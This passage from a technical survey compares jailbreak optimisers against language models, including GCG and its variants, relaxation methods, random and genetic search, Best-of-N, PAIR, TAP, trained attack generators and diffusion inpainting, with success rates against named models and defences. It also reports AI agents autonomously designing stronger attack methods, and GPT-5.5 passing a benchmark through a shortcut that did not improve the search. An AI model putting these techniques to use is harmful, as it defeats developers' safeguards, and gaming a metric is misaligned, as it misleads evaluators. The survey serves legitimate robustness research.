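With 512 candidates per step, a 500-step run makes 256,000 exact evaluations, which account for most of the computation. The published algorithm always replaces the current suffix with the best of the 512 candidates, even if that raises the loss.

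Suppose the cooking assistant's suffix is "blue chair" and the loss on "Sure, here is" is 7.34. GCG keeps two candidates to replace "blue" ("kindly" and "tomato") and two to replace "chair" ("recipe" and "seven"). It draws three of these four replacements and runs the model on each resulting suffix. The loss is 7.9 for "kindly chair", 6.8 for "blue recipe" and 5.2 for "blue seven", so the next step starts from "blue seven".

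AutoPrompt, the 2020 method that GCG extends, differs only in that it chooses a single position before each step and tests replacements only there. If it had chosen the first position in the example, it would have tested "kindly" and "tomato" and missed "seven". AutoPrompt's results can look as odd as GCG's. The best prompt Shin and colleagues found for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review.

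Zou and colleagues gave the two methods the same number of tests per step and were surprised by how much the difference between them mattered. AutoPrompt probably did worse because it can use a whole step on a position where no replacement helps. If it sampled candidates as GCG does, it also wasted at least half its tests on repeats, because its 512 draws came from only 256 tokens.

The table repeats the Vicuna figures given earlier and adds the older methods' results on Llama-2. All the results are for 100 exact strings. GBDA and PEZ are continuous methods.

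| Method | Vicuna-7B, strings forced | Vicuna-7B, final loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, strings forced | Llama-2-7B-Chat, final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

The choice of optimiser mattered much less when the attack only had to make the model answer a harmful request. On Llama-2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of requests and GCG on 56%. Making the model produce an exact string is therefore the better test of an optimiser. The table is now mainly of historical interest, since both models are small and date from 2023, but it explains why GCG became the standard method.

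GCG can work with a rough gradient because it tests its candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's intermediate activations. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests against Qwen2.5-3B with the real gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. These differences are within the margin of error, and the predicted version processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. The formula must be refitted for each model and objective.

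Ciosek and colleagues also tried suffixes of random tokens without any search, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests against Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% against Llama-2-7B. So when GCG scores low, some of its successes may not come from optimisation. They did not try a search that proposes random token swaps and tests each one exactly, which would have shown how much the gradient contributes.

### Blending tokens and rounding back

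In a continuous relaxation, a position in the suffix can hold a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "whisk" and 40% "stir". The model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all 20 positions at once in small steps, as in an attack on an image. But a chat window accepts only text, so the attack eventually has to choose a real token for each position.

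Rounding to real tokens can undo most of the search's progress, because a mixture of tokens can have a low loss even when each token alone has a high one. For example, a blend of "whisk" and "stir" might have a loss of 0.2, while "whisk" alone has a loss of 5.1 and "stir" 4.8. Rounding one position also changes the context for which the search optimised the other 19. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this problem the "projection gap".

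*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA and used it on text classifiers. GBDA optimises a table that holds a probability for every token at every position. A 20-token suffix would need 640,000 numbers, and the paper says the table is far larger than most attacks need. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the search draws soft samples from the table using the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds random noise and has a temperature setting. At a low temperature, each sample is close to a single token. After the search, GBDA draws real tokens from the table.

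Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the samples in this scheme may look like single tokens while the probabilities behind them remain spread over many. The tokens drawn at the end can then differ from the ones that gave a low loss during the search.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) introduced PEZ, which rounds to real tokens at every step. PEZ stores a continuous embedding for each position but runs the model on the nearest real token's embedding. It computes the gradient at that real embedding, applies it to the stored one and repeats. PEZ switches to a new token as soon as it becomes the nearest one, whereas GCG compares the true losses of many swaps before choosing.

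Some applications don't need real tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses GCG, PEZ and unrounded "soft" suffixes to build steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour.

Projected gradient descent is a standard attack on image classifiers. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues adapted it to text by representing each position as a mixture of tokens, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Suppose a position has weights of 0.5 on "whisk", 0.3 on "stir" and 0.2 on "fold", and a gradient step changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. The method then projects these weights to the nearest valid mixture, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, by subtracting 0.15 from each and setting negative results to zero. This projection tends to remove tokens from the mixture, which leaves less to round when the mixture is converted to a single token.

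A second projection limits how evenly the weight can be spread, measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. This is 0.375 for the mixture above and 0 for a single token. After each update, the method takes the token with the largest weight at every position, calculates the loss of the resulting suffix and keeps the best suffix found so far. The search still moves through mixtures, but the result doesn't depend on a single rounding at the end.

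On Vicuna-7B, with 60 seconds of computing time per prompt, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The 87% benefits from running 25 prompts in parallel and dividing the time among them. Memory limits also restricted GCG to batches of 256, half the size that Zou and colleagues used. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of just 4% for GBDA on the same model. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA, which suggests that poor settings had made it look worse than it was.

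The second projection reduced the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error, so most of the improvement over GBDA came from representing mixtures differently. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the projections cut the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, but the search still sometimes needed many iterations to find a better real suffix.

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), known as ADC, starts with dense mixtures of many tokens and makes them sparser during the search, so little rounding is needed at the end. Researchers often develop such methods to save time and memory. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) acknowledges that GCG clearly outperformed earlier gradient-based attacks but criticises its long running time and heavy memory use.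 Geisler and colleagues later used projected gradient descent with the judge-based objective described in the previous section. Their version samples replies to the rounded prompt and applies the resulting gradient to the mixture.

### What GCG's descendants change

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attack methods published between 2019 and 2026. Many keep GCG's cycle of proposing, testing and replacing tokens but change one part of it.

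| Part of GCG | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | TAO-Attack | Penalises refusals and harmless continuations |
| Loss | AttnGCG | Rewards the model for attending to the suffix while it writes the reply |
| Loss | DeGCG | Alternates between the first target token and the whole target |
| Gradient | MAC | Carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps |
| Gradient | LSGM | Rescales the gradient as it passes back through certain layers |
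| Gradient | LILA | Adds a loss on the model's intermediate activations |
| Ranking | TAO-Attack | Considers alignment before the size of the estimated drop |
| Replacement | I-GCG | Changes several tokens in one step |
| Testing | Probe Sampling | Uses a small model to help screen candidates |
| Position | SlotGCG | Inserts tokens inside the request as well as after it |
| Budget | BOSS | Replaces one long search with several short ones |

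*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) introduces LSGM and LILA to address the gap between the gradient's estimate of a token swap's effect and the real effect. The paper compares this gap to a known problem in image recognition, where an attacker has the gradient of a substitute classifier but not of the classifier under attack. It adapts existing corrections for that problem to text.

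BOSS, the method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, addresses a weakness of GCG's greedy search. GCG continues from one suffix at each step and discards the rest, so an early choice can commit it to a poor region. Ebrahimi and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017 with HotFlip, which fooled its classifier more often when it developed ten partial solutions in parallel than when it always took the single best change.

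BOSS divides the usual 500 steps among several searches. It starts ten searches from the same suffix with different random draws, runs each for 30 steps, then continues four of them for another 50 steps each. This leaves 14 suffixes to choose from. Each suffix has to work on 20 training requests at once. BOSS first sets aside suffixes that bring too few of the requests below a loss threshold. It ranks the others by a weighted sum of the average loss over all 20 requests and the average over the hardest half.

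On 200 HarmBench requests, BOSS raised GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%, and I-GCG's from 29.8% to 66.8%. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zou and colleagues, because every prompt also included an explicit instruction to begin the reply with the target opening.

*Breadth Beats Depth* attributes the improvement to both running several searches and selecting better among them, but its experiments only partly separate the two effects. GCG reached 55.0% when BOSS used its own ranking only to choose which searches to continue and used plain average loss for the final choice. It reached 65.2% when BOSS used its ranking only for the final choice. The paper doesn't report a version with several searches and plain average loss throughout. Starting with several searches generally gave better results than starting with one, and results often peaked at around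 ten, because starting more searches leaves fewer steps for continuing the good ones.

BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195. The paper attributes this to the staged design, but the total number of steps was the same, so something else must have made each step faster or allowed steps to run in parallel.

### AI agents redesign the optimiser

Papers on methods derived from GCG use different prompts, judges and budgets, so it is hard to tell which changes help. *Claudini* compared the methods on one test without any harmful content. The target was ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the attack could choose 15 input tokens, with no request alongside them. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the test isolates the quality of the optimiser. Every method had the same computing budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack. The researchers removed most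 components specific to jailbreaking, so a method that relies on them could do badly on this test and still be a good jailbreak.

GCG's loss averaged 4.43 over five models with its default settings. Only seven other entries had a lower average, and the best of them, which used LSGM, averaged 3.23. The researchers then used Optuna, a standard tuning tool, to adjust the settings of the 25 most promising methods, with 100 trials for each. Tuning alone lowered GCG's average to 3.26, almost matching the untuned LSGM entry. Much of the reported progress since 2023 could therefore be due as much to better settings as to better ideas.

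The researchers also asked AI agents to improve the optimiser. In the main run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and results of all 33 methods. It repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it and read the results without human involvement. It did not write suffixes itself. It ran 100 experiments on five random targets, starting with Qwen-2.5-7B and moving to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled. The researchers tested the resulting methods on targets the agent hadn't seen.

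On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's best method, version 82, had a loss of 0.26 on these new targets, compared with 2.45 for the strongest tuned baseline. These losses appear to be averages per target token, because a model guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens would score 10.4 on each. If so, the model gave each correct token a typical probability of about 0.77 with version 82 and about 0.09 with the baseline.

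The advantage was smaller on other models. The table below comes from a larger evaluation with slightly different figures for Qwen. It shows the tuned baseline with the lowest average. The agent never worked on the last two models.

| Model | GCG, default | GCG, tuned | Best tuned baseline | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
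| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Version 82 did well on Llama-3-8B, which was not used to develop it, but on Llama-2-7B it did worse than GCG with default settings. Part of its lead in the average comes from the design of the comparison, because Optuna tuned the baselines only on Qwen while the agent worked on three models. The older methods also rank differently from model to model. Untuned ADC had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, but its loss on Qwen was 8.62. Testing one optimiser on one model may therefore measure how well the two suit each other as much as it measures the model's robustness.

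Most of the agent's progress came from recombining published ideas. Its first attempt merged several improvements to GCG and reached a training loss of 5.24. It then combined ADC with LSGM instead, which brought the loss to 0.54 after some tuning. Version 82 merged two variants of ADC, added a mild form of LSGM, and reached a training loss of 0.12 after dozens of changes to the settings. Many other combinations failed, including several other ADC variants with losses above 10.

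The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a stalled search. One variant replaced tokens at random after a set number of steps without improvement, but its best training loss was 0.37, so the winning method didn't depend on it. The agent also relied heavily on the library of earlier work. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, and suggests that a set-up that allowed smaller, more exploratory experiments might produce one.

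Other agents' results varied widely. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude, with a loss of 0.24 on new targets, and the two independently arrived at the same basic method. GLM-5.1 got no lower than 3.64. The methods also worked on more than random tokens. Without further development, the best ones from Claude and Kimi forced Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, to output the word "Hacked" on all 50 test instructions. The best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%.

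OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the lowest loss on Qwen, 0.04 on new targets, with a shortcut it found within eight attempts. The 15-token input had room for the ten-token target, so GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting input, and Qwen only had to repeat it. The rules allowed this, but it made the optimiser no better at searching. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left the result out of the main comparison. GPT-5.5's best remaining method had a loss of 2.10. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut method did worse than the tuned baselines.

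## Searching without gradients, and training models to write the inputs

GCG needs the model's weights. An attacker without them has to choose each input based on the model's responses to earlier ones. Those responses may include token probabilities or contain only text, which the attacker can pass to a judge for a score or a yes-or-no verdict.

The kind of feedback determines how much the attacker learns from each query. Token probabilities can show which of two refused inputs came closer to working. A judge that rates replies from 1 to 10 would probably give both refusals a 1, so an attacker who relies on it has to try more inputs or propose better ones.

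### Random search with token probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, use random local search on a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step they replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, query the model, and keep the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first token of the reply. A run lasts up to 10,000 steps, and the method allows ten restarts, though one run was usually enough. Because the method needs no backward pass, it takes less memory than GCG on open models.

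The suffix goes at the end of a long prompt template that the researchers wrote by hand, so their results measure the effect of the template as well as the search. On 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone never succeeded, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. The rate reached 100% when they started the search on harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request, so that result doesn't show that the search helps.

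Which models the method can attack depends on what their providers reveal. Anthropic's Claude models didn't expose token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked them by transfer or prefilling instead. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on a setting that let users shift token probabilities, and stopped working when OpenAI changed how it behaved. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a black-box attack, argues that random search is limited in realistic conditions because it needs token probabilities, templates for each model and up to 10,000 queries per request.

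Nurlanov and colleagues dropped the template. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), tests a batch of random token swaps at each step and continues from the one with the lowest loss. This is close to GCG without the gradient filter, so comparing the two shows roughly what the gradient contributes. The simplest version of RAILS did about as well as GCG against Llama-2 when each had about 250,000 evaluations, so the gradient seems to add little when the goal is compliance. It could matter more when the goal is an exact string, since the choice of optimiser made a bigger difference there in earlier tests.

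Because RAILS doesn't use gradients, it can also attack several models with different vocabularies at once. Each model splits the candidate text into its own tokens and computes its own loss, and the search minimises a weighted sum of these losses.

The full version of RAILS, which keeps varied candidates and uses a classifier to choose among them, scored 90.2% against Llama-2. But the scores it is compared with come from other papers, and on Llama-3 the template-based random search scored slightly higher than RAILS, 95.0% to 92.7%.

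### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used one to find a universal suffix using only the text of the model's replies. They used a separate model to convert the text they wanted and the actual reply into vectors that represent their meaning. The more similar the two vectors were, the higher the suffix scored.

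Measuring how closely a response resembles the target text gives the attacker a graded score without token probabilities, but the score is rough. If the target text is about pancakes, a refusal that mentions pancakes might resemble it just because both are on the same subject.

The search took many queries because Lapid and colleagues tested each suffix on 50 randomly chosen requests. A population of 10 suffixes over 100 generations took 50,000 queries, and a population of 30 took 150,000. Each search produced one suffix meant to work with any request. The suffixes were meaningless strings of tokens, which the researchers acknowledge a filter might detect.

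Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, wanted prompts that read like ordinary text. They start from a hand-written jailbreak and have a language model rewrite it in different ways to create the population. Each prompt's score is the negative of its token-forcing loss on an affirmative opening. The search then works on words and sentences in turn:

- It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.
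- It carries the best prompts over unchanged, and mixes sentences from the others, choosing higher-scoring prompts more often.

The search stops when the model's reply no longer contains any phrase from a list of refusals, or when it reaches its limit.

Papers differ in how they classify AutoDAN. *REPRO* calls it white-box, while *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, presents it as an extension of black-box genetic search. AutoDAN uses no gradients, but it needs the probability of every token in the target string, which a service that returns only text won't provide.

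It is also unclear how much the evolution helps. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) compared AutoDAN with five other attacks and attributes most of AutoDAN's success to the hand-written starting prompt, with only a modest improvement from the search. A high score for AutoDAN may therefore mostly show that the model is vulnerable to an already known prompt.

### Repeated sampling

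*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest feedback, a yes or no from a judge. The program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitalisation and alters characters, so the pancake request might become "hOw dO I mkae pAncaKes". It sends the result to the model and stops if the judge accepts the reply. Otherwise it starts again from the original request, so failed attempts don't guide the search.

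With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet complied with only 0.6% when asked once in plain words. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 50% against GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% against Sonnet.

Some of these successes could be luck, because a model that picks its words at random will occasionally comply with a plain request. To check, Hughes and colleagues compared 500 altered versions of a request with 500 copies of the unaltered one. On three commercial models, the altered versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, so the alterations do help. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time. They found no pattern to which alterations succeeded.

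With so many attempts, even a small error rate in the judge matters. A judge that wrongly accepts one refusal in 1,000 would almost certainly accept at least one out of 10,000 refusals. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply their judge had flagged and removed the false successes.

### Having a language model rewrite the request

A search can also save queries by proposing better inputs. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a second language model as the attacker:

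1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt meant to get it answered.
2. The target model replies to that prompt, without seeing earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the reply and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes a new prompt.

PAIR is a fixed-target attack because the request stays the same while a program searches for wording that gets it answered. PAIR doesn't need a target string, since the judge can accept a reply with any opening.

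By default PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 evaluations for GCG. It succeeded on 88% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on Vicuna took an average of 10 queries. An attack on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

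The rewriting loop may contribute less than the attacker model's first ideas. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to succeed on its first or second attempt, and that very long conversations became repetitive. They gave the attacker model three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 successful attacks on Vicuna.

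PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, while GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69%, perhaps because its own safety training interfered. A low score may therefore reflect a weak attacker as well as a robust target.

A rewritten request can drift from the original. The attacker model might turn a question about making pancakes into one about their history, which the cooking assistant would answer. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) uses a judge to discard off-topic prompts before they reach the target. Its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), also extends PAIR by writing four rewrites of each prompt instead of one. After the target replies, TAP keeps the ten prompts whose replies scored highest on a scale from 1 to 10. It then rewrites those, for up to ten rounds.

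On 50 AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded on 94% against GPT-4o with an average of 16.2 queries, compared with 78% and 40.3 queries for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each addition in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version of TAP | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching made the bigger difference to success, even though the version without it could start again up to 40 times. The off-topic check mainly saved queries. Success also fell without it, possibly because off-topic prompts took up places among the ten prompts kept. Neither addition helped much against Llama-2, where TAP succeeded on 4% of requests.

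### Paying for the search in advance

All these methods start again for each new request, unless they look for a universal input. Amortised methods instead train a model once to write attacks. If training took the equivalent of a million evaluations and each request then took 100 attempts, then for four or more requests the trained model would need fewer evaluations in total than running GCG separately on each one.

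Andriushchenko and colleagues describe AmpleGCG (Liao and Sun, 2024) as training a model to write strings like those GCG finds. According to *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024), AdvPrompter instead alternates between searching for suffixes that work and training a generator to produce them. The generator can then write a suffix for a new request quickly, but training it requires more than black-box access.

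Basani and Zhang designed GASP to train a similar generator using only the target's replies. The generator first learns from a collection of general-purpose suffixes. It then writes a set of candidate suffixes for each training request, and GASP represents each one as a vector. A statistical model uses the scores of candidates already tested to predict which others will score well, so the search can send only the promising or uncertain ones to the target. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 on 21 kinds of harm. Finally, GASP trains the generator to prefer the suffixes with higher scores.

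A trained generator often finds one successful formula and repeats it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it rewards the generator for the average score of its prompts, and the easiest way to raise that average is to keep writing its highest-scoring prompt.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, instead train the attacker as a GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards always writing the first. A GFlowNet should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. For a prompt x with reward R(x), the training loss is:

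(log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])²

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all prompts. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z, so that the attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, as intended. The reward is the product of a term based on a classifier's toxicity score for the target's replies and a term based on how natural the prompt is, as measured by an ordinary language model.

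Safety training makes successful prompts rare, so the GFlowNet has little to learn from. Against Gemma-2b-it, only 11.6% of its prompts drew a toxic reply. Lee and colleagues therefore collected the prompts that scored well during training and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, which raised the rate to 85.2%. Against Llama-2, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two.

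A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored even higher against Gemma, at 98.5%, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt failed every time on nine of the ten other models Lee and colleagues tried.

The GFlowNet method has a looser target than the other methods here. It uses a fixed classifier to identify toxic replies but has no fixed list of requests, so the attacker can choose what harmful thing to ask for. Its 85.2% is the share of generated prompts that drew a toxic reply, whereas PAIR's 88% is the share of listed requests that it got the model to answer.

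### Fixing the reply and filling in the prompt

A language model that writes from left to right gives the probability of a reply y after a prompt x, but the attacker wants the reverse, a prompt that is likely to have come before a chosen reply. Diffusion language models make this easier. Their training hides tokens anywhere in a text and has the model restore them, so they learn how prompts and replies go together:

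p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y)

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* uses a diffusion language model to write attacks by "inpainting", which means filling in missing text. The attacker sets the reply to the target string, such as "Sure, here is how to make pancakes", and leaves the prompt blank. The diffusion model fills in the whole text over 64 steps, and the program restores the target string after each step in case the model has changed it. The attacker then sends the resulting prompt, which might be an ordinary question about breakfast, to the model under attack.

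The diffusion model needs no training for the attack and no access to the target. If each prompt has a probability α of working, and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is:

1 − (1 − α)^N

If α is 0.01, 100 prompts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The paper argues that α shouldn't be tiny, because the diffusion model and the target were trained on similar text and should have learned roughly the same relationship between prompts and replies. In support of this, diffusion models trained on more text produced better attacks on the most robust targets. Versions trained to follow instructions did poorly, apparently because that training taught them only to predict replies from prompts.

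On JailbreakBench, using 100 prompts per request, the method succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Best-of-N succeeded on 13%, and GCG, using suffixes optimised on an open model, succeeded on 4%.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls the method a nearly free baseline that new diffusion attacks should have to beat. "Nearly free" covers only writing the prompts, since the attacker still has to send them and judge the replies. The survey also warns that the method may be unreliable for harms that developers filtered out of the diffusion model's training text.

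An earlier method, *DiffusionAttacker* (2024), trains a diffusion model to rewrite harmful requests. Its loss is based on the target's internal activations, so the method needs white-box access, unlike inpainting.

Developers can also use these prompts to defend models. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that, in later work, training models on prompts from a diffusion model greatly reduced the success of inpainting and improved robustness to attacks the models hadn't seen.

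### Access, queries and the prompts themselves

| Method | Needed from the target | Queries to the target | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (2025) | Probability of one token | Up to 10,000 per run | Readable template with a meaningless suffix |
| RAILS (2026) | Probabilities of the target string | About 250,000 per request in the comparison with GCG | Suffix with no readability requirement |
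| Genetic suffix search (2023) | Text of replies | 50,000 to 150,000 for one universal suffix | Meaningless suffix |
| AutoDAN (2023) | Probabilities of the target string | Every prompt in every generation | Readable variations on one jailbreak |
| Best-of-N (2024) | Text, for a yes or no | Up to 10,000 per request | The same request with altered spelling |
| PAIR (2023) | Text, for a yes or no and for rewriting | Up to 90 per request | Readable, mostly role-play when attacking Vicuna |
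| TAP (2023) | Text, for a score and for rewriting | Average of 12 to 116 per request, depending on the model | Readable rewrites of several kinds |
| GFlowNet (2024) | Text, for a classifier's score during training | Several replies per training prompt | Readable and varied |
| Diffusion inpainting (2025) | Nothing while writing prompts | 100 or 2,000 prompts per request | Readable and varied |

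Readability matters when a developer filters inputs by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Chao and colleagues added such a filter to Vicuna and retested prompts that they had developed without it. GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The prompts from diffusion inpainting had about the same perplexity as ordinary prompts, so this kind of filter is unlikely to stop them.

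The diffusion experiments come closest to a direct comparison, since they tested six attacks on the same requests with the same judge. The last three columns show versions of Llama 3 8B with different kinds of extra robustness training. PGD is the projected gradient descent method described earlier.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
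| GCG | 96% | 70% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| PGD | 68% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 59% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 57% | 25% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 77% | 6% | 2% |
| Diffusion inpainting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Inpainting clearly did best, and the MixAT model would have seemed almost unbreakable if tested with only the other five attacks. But the comparison was unequal, because Inpainting had 2,000 prompts per request and needed only one to succeed, while the other attacks generally kept the settings from their original papers, which for PAIR means at most 90 queries. The ranking of the older attacks also depends on the model. AutoDAN beat PAIR on ordinary Llama 3 but lost to it on the version with latent adversarial training.

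Results from separate papers are even harder to rank. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a figure they took from the PAIR paper. The July 2024 version of that paper reports 2% for the same attack and model, using different requests and a stricter judge. Best-of-N shows a similar gap on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Hughes and colleagues reported 52% after checking the successes by hand. The diffusion experiments used other requests and an automatic judge, and the reported rate was 77%.

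## One input for many requests and many models

Most of the attacks described so far search for an input that works for one request on one model, but some aim for more general inputs. A suffix is universal if it works when added to many different requests. It transfers if it works on a model that wasn't used in the search. A suffix can have either property without the other. For example, one suffix might get the cooking assistant to answer any forbidden question about breakfast but fail on another company's assistant, while another might get only the pancake recipe, but from every assistant.

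Papers use different terms for transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call it "intra-model transfer" when a suffix optimised for one request works on another request, and "inter-model transfer" when it works on another model.

Researchers had already found both properties in attacks on image classifiers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one tiny change could make a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that the same change often fooled other classifiers. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues published text triggers that each worked on many inputs, and some that they made for a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

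### Adding up the losses

To look for a universal suffix, an attacker can add up the token-forcing loss over many requests. To look for one that transfers, the attacker can add it up over several models as well. For a suffix s, the total is:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(tⱼ | xⱼ, s)

Here xⱼ is a request, tⱼ is the affirmative opening that matches it, and pₘ is the probability under model m.

Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.2 on the pancake request and 5.0 on a request for an omelette, while another has 1.5 and 1.6. The totals are 5.2 and 3.1, so the search keeps the second suffix, which does moderately well on both requests.

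Zou and colleagues minimised this total with GCG. At each step they summed the gradients to propose token swaps and summed the losses to choose among the swaps they tested. They limited the size of each gradient before adding it so that no single request would dominate. They started with one request and added another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, because this gave better results than optimising for every request from the start. Adding gradients across models is simple only if the models share a vocabulary, since each gradient has one entry per token.

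The formula covers only models the attacker can run, so it doesn't reward success on a commercial model. The attacker has to hope a suffix that works on several open models relies on something the commercial model shares with them.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues first tested universality on one model at a time, optimising a suffix for 25 AdvBench requests and then trying it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B it succeeded on all the training requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the rates were 88% and 84%. The small gaps show that the suffixes hadn't just fitted the training requests, although the new requests came from the same dataset and covered similar themes. AutoPrompt's shared suffix did as well as GCG's on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 it succeeded on only 35% of the new requests.

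For the transfer test, they optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. All three used 25 training requests. They then sent 388 other requests to commercial models:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
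| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives some different figures, such as 53.6% for GPT-4, but these are the ones in its table of results.

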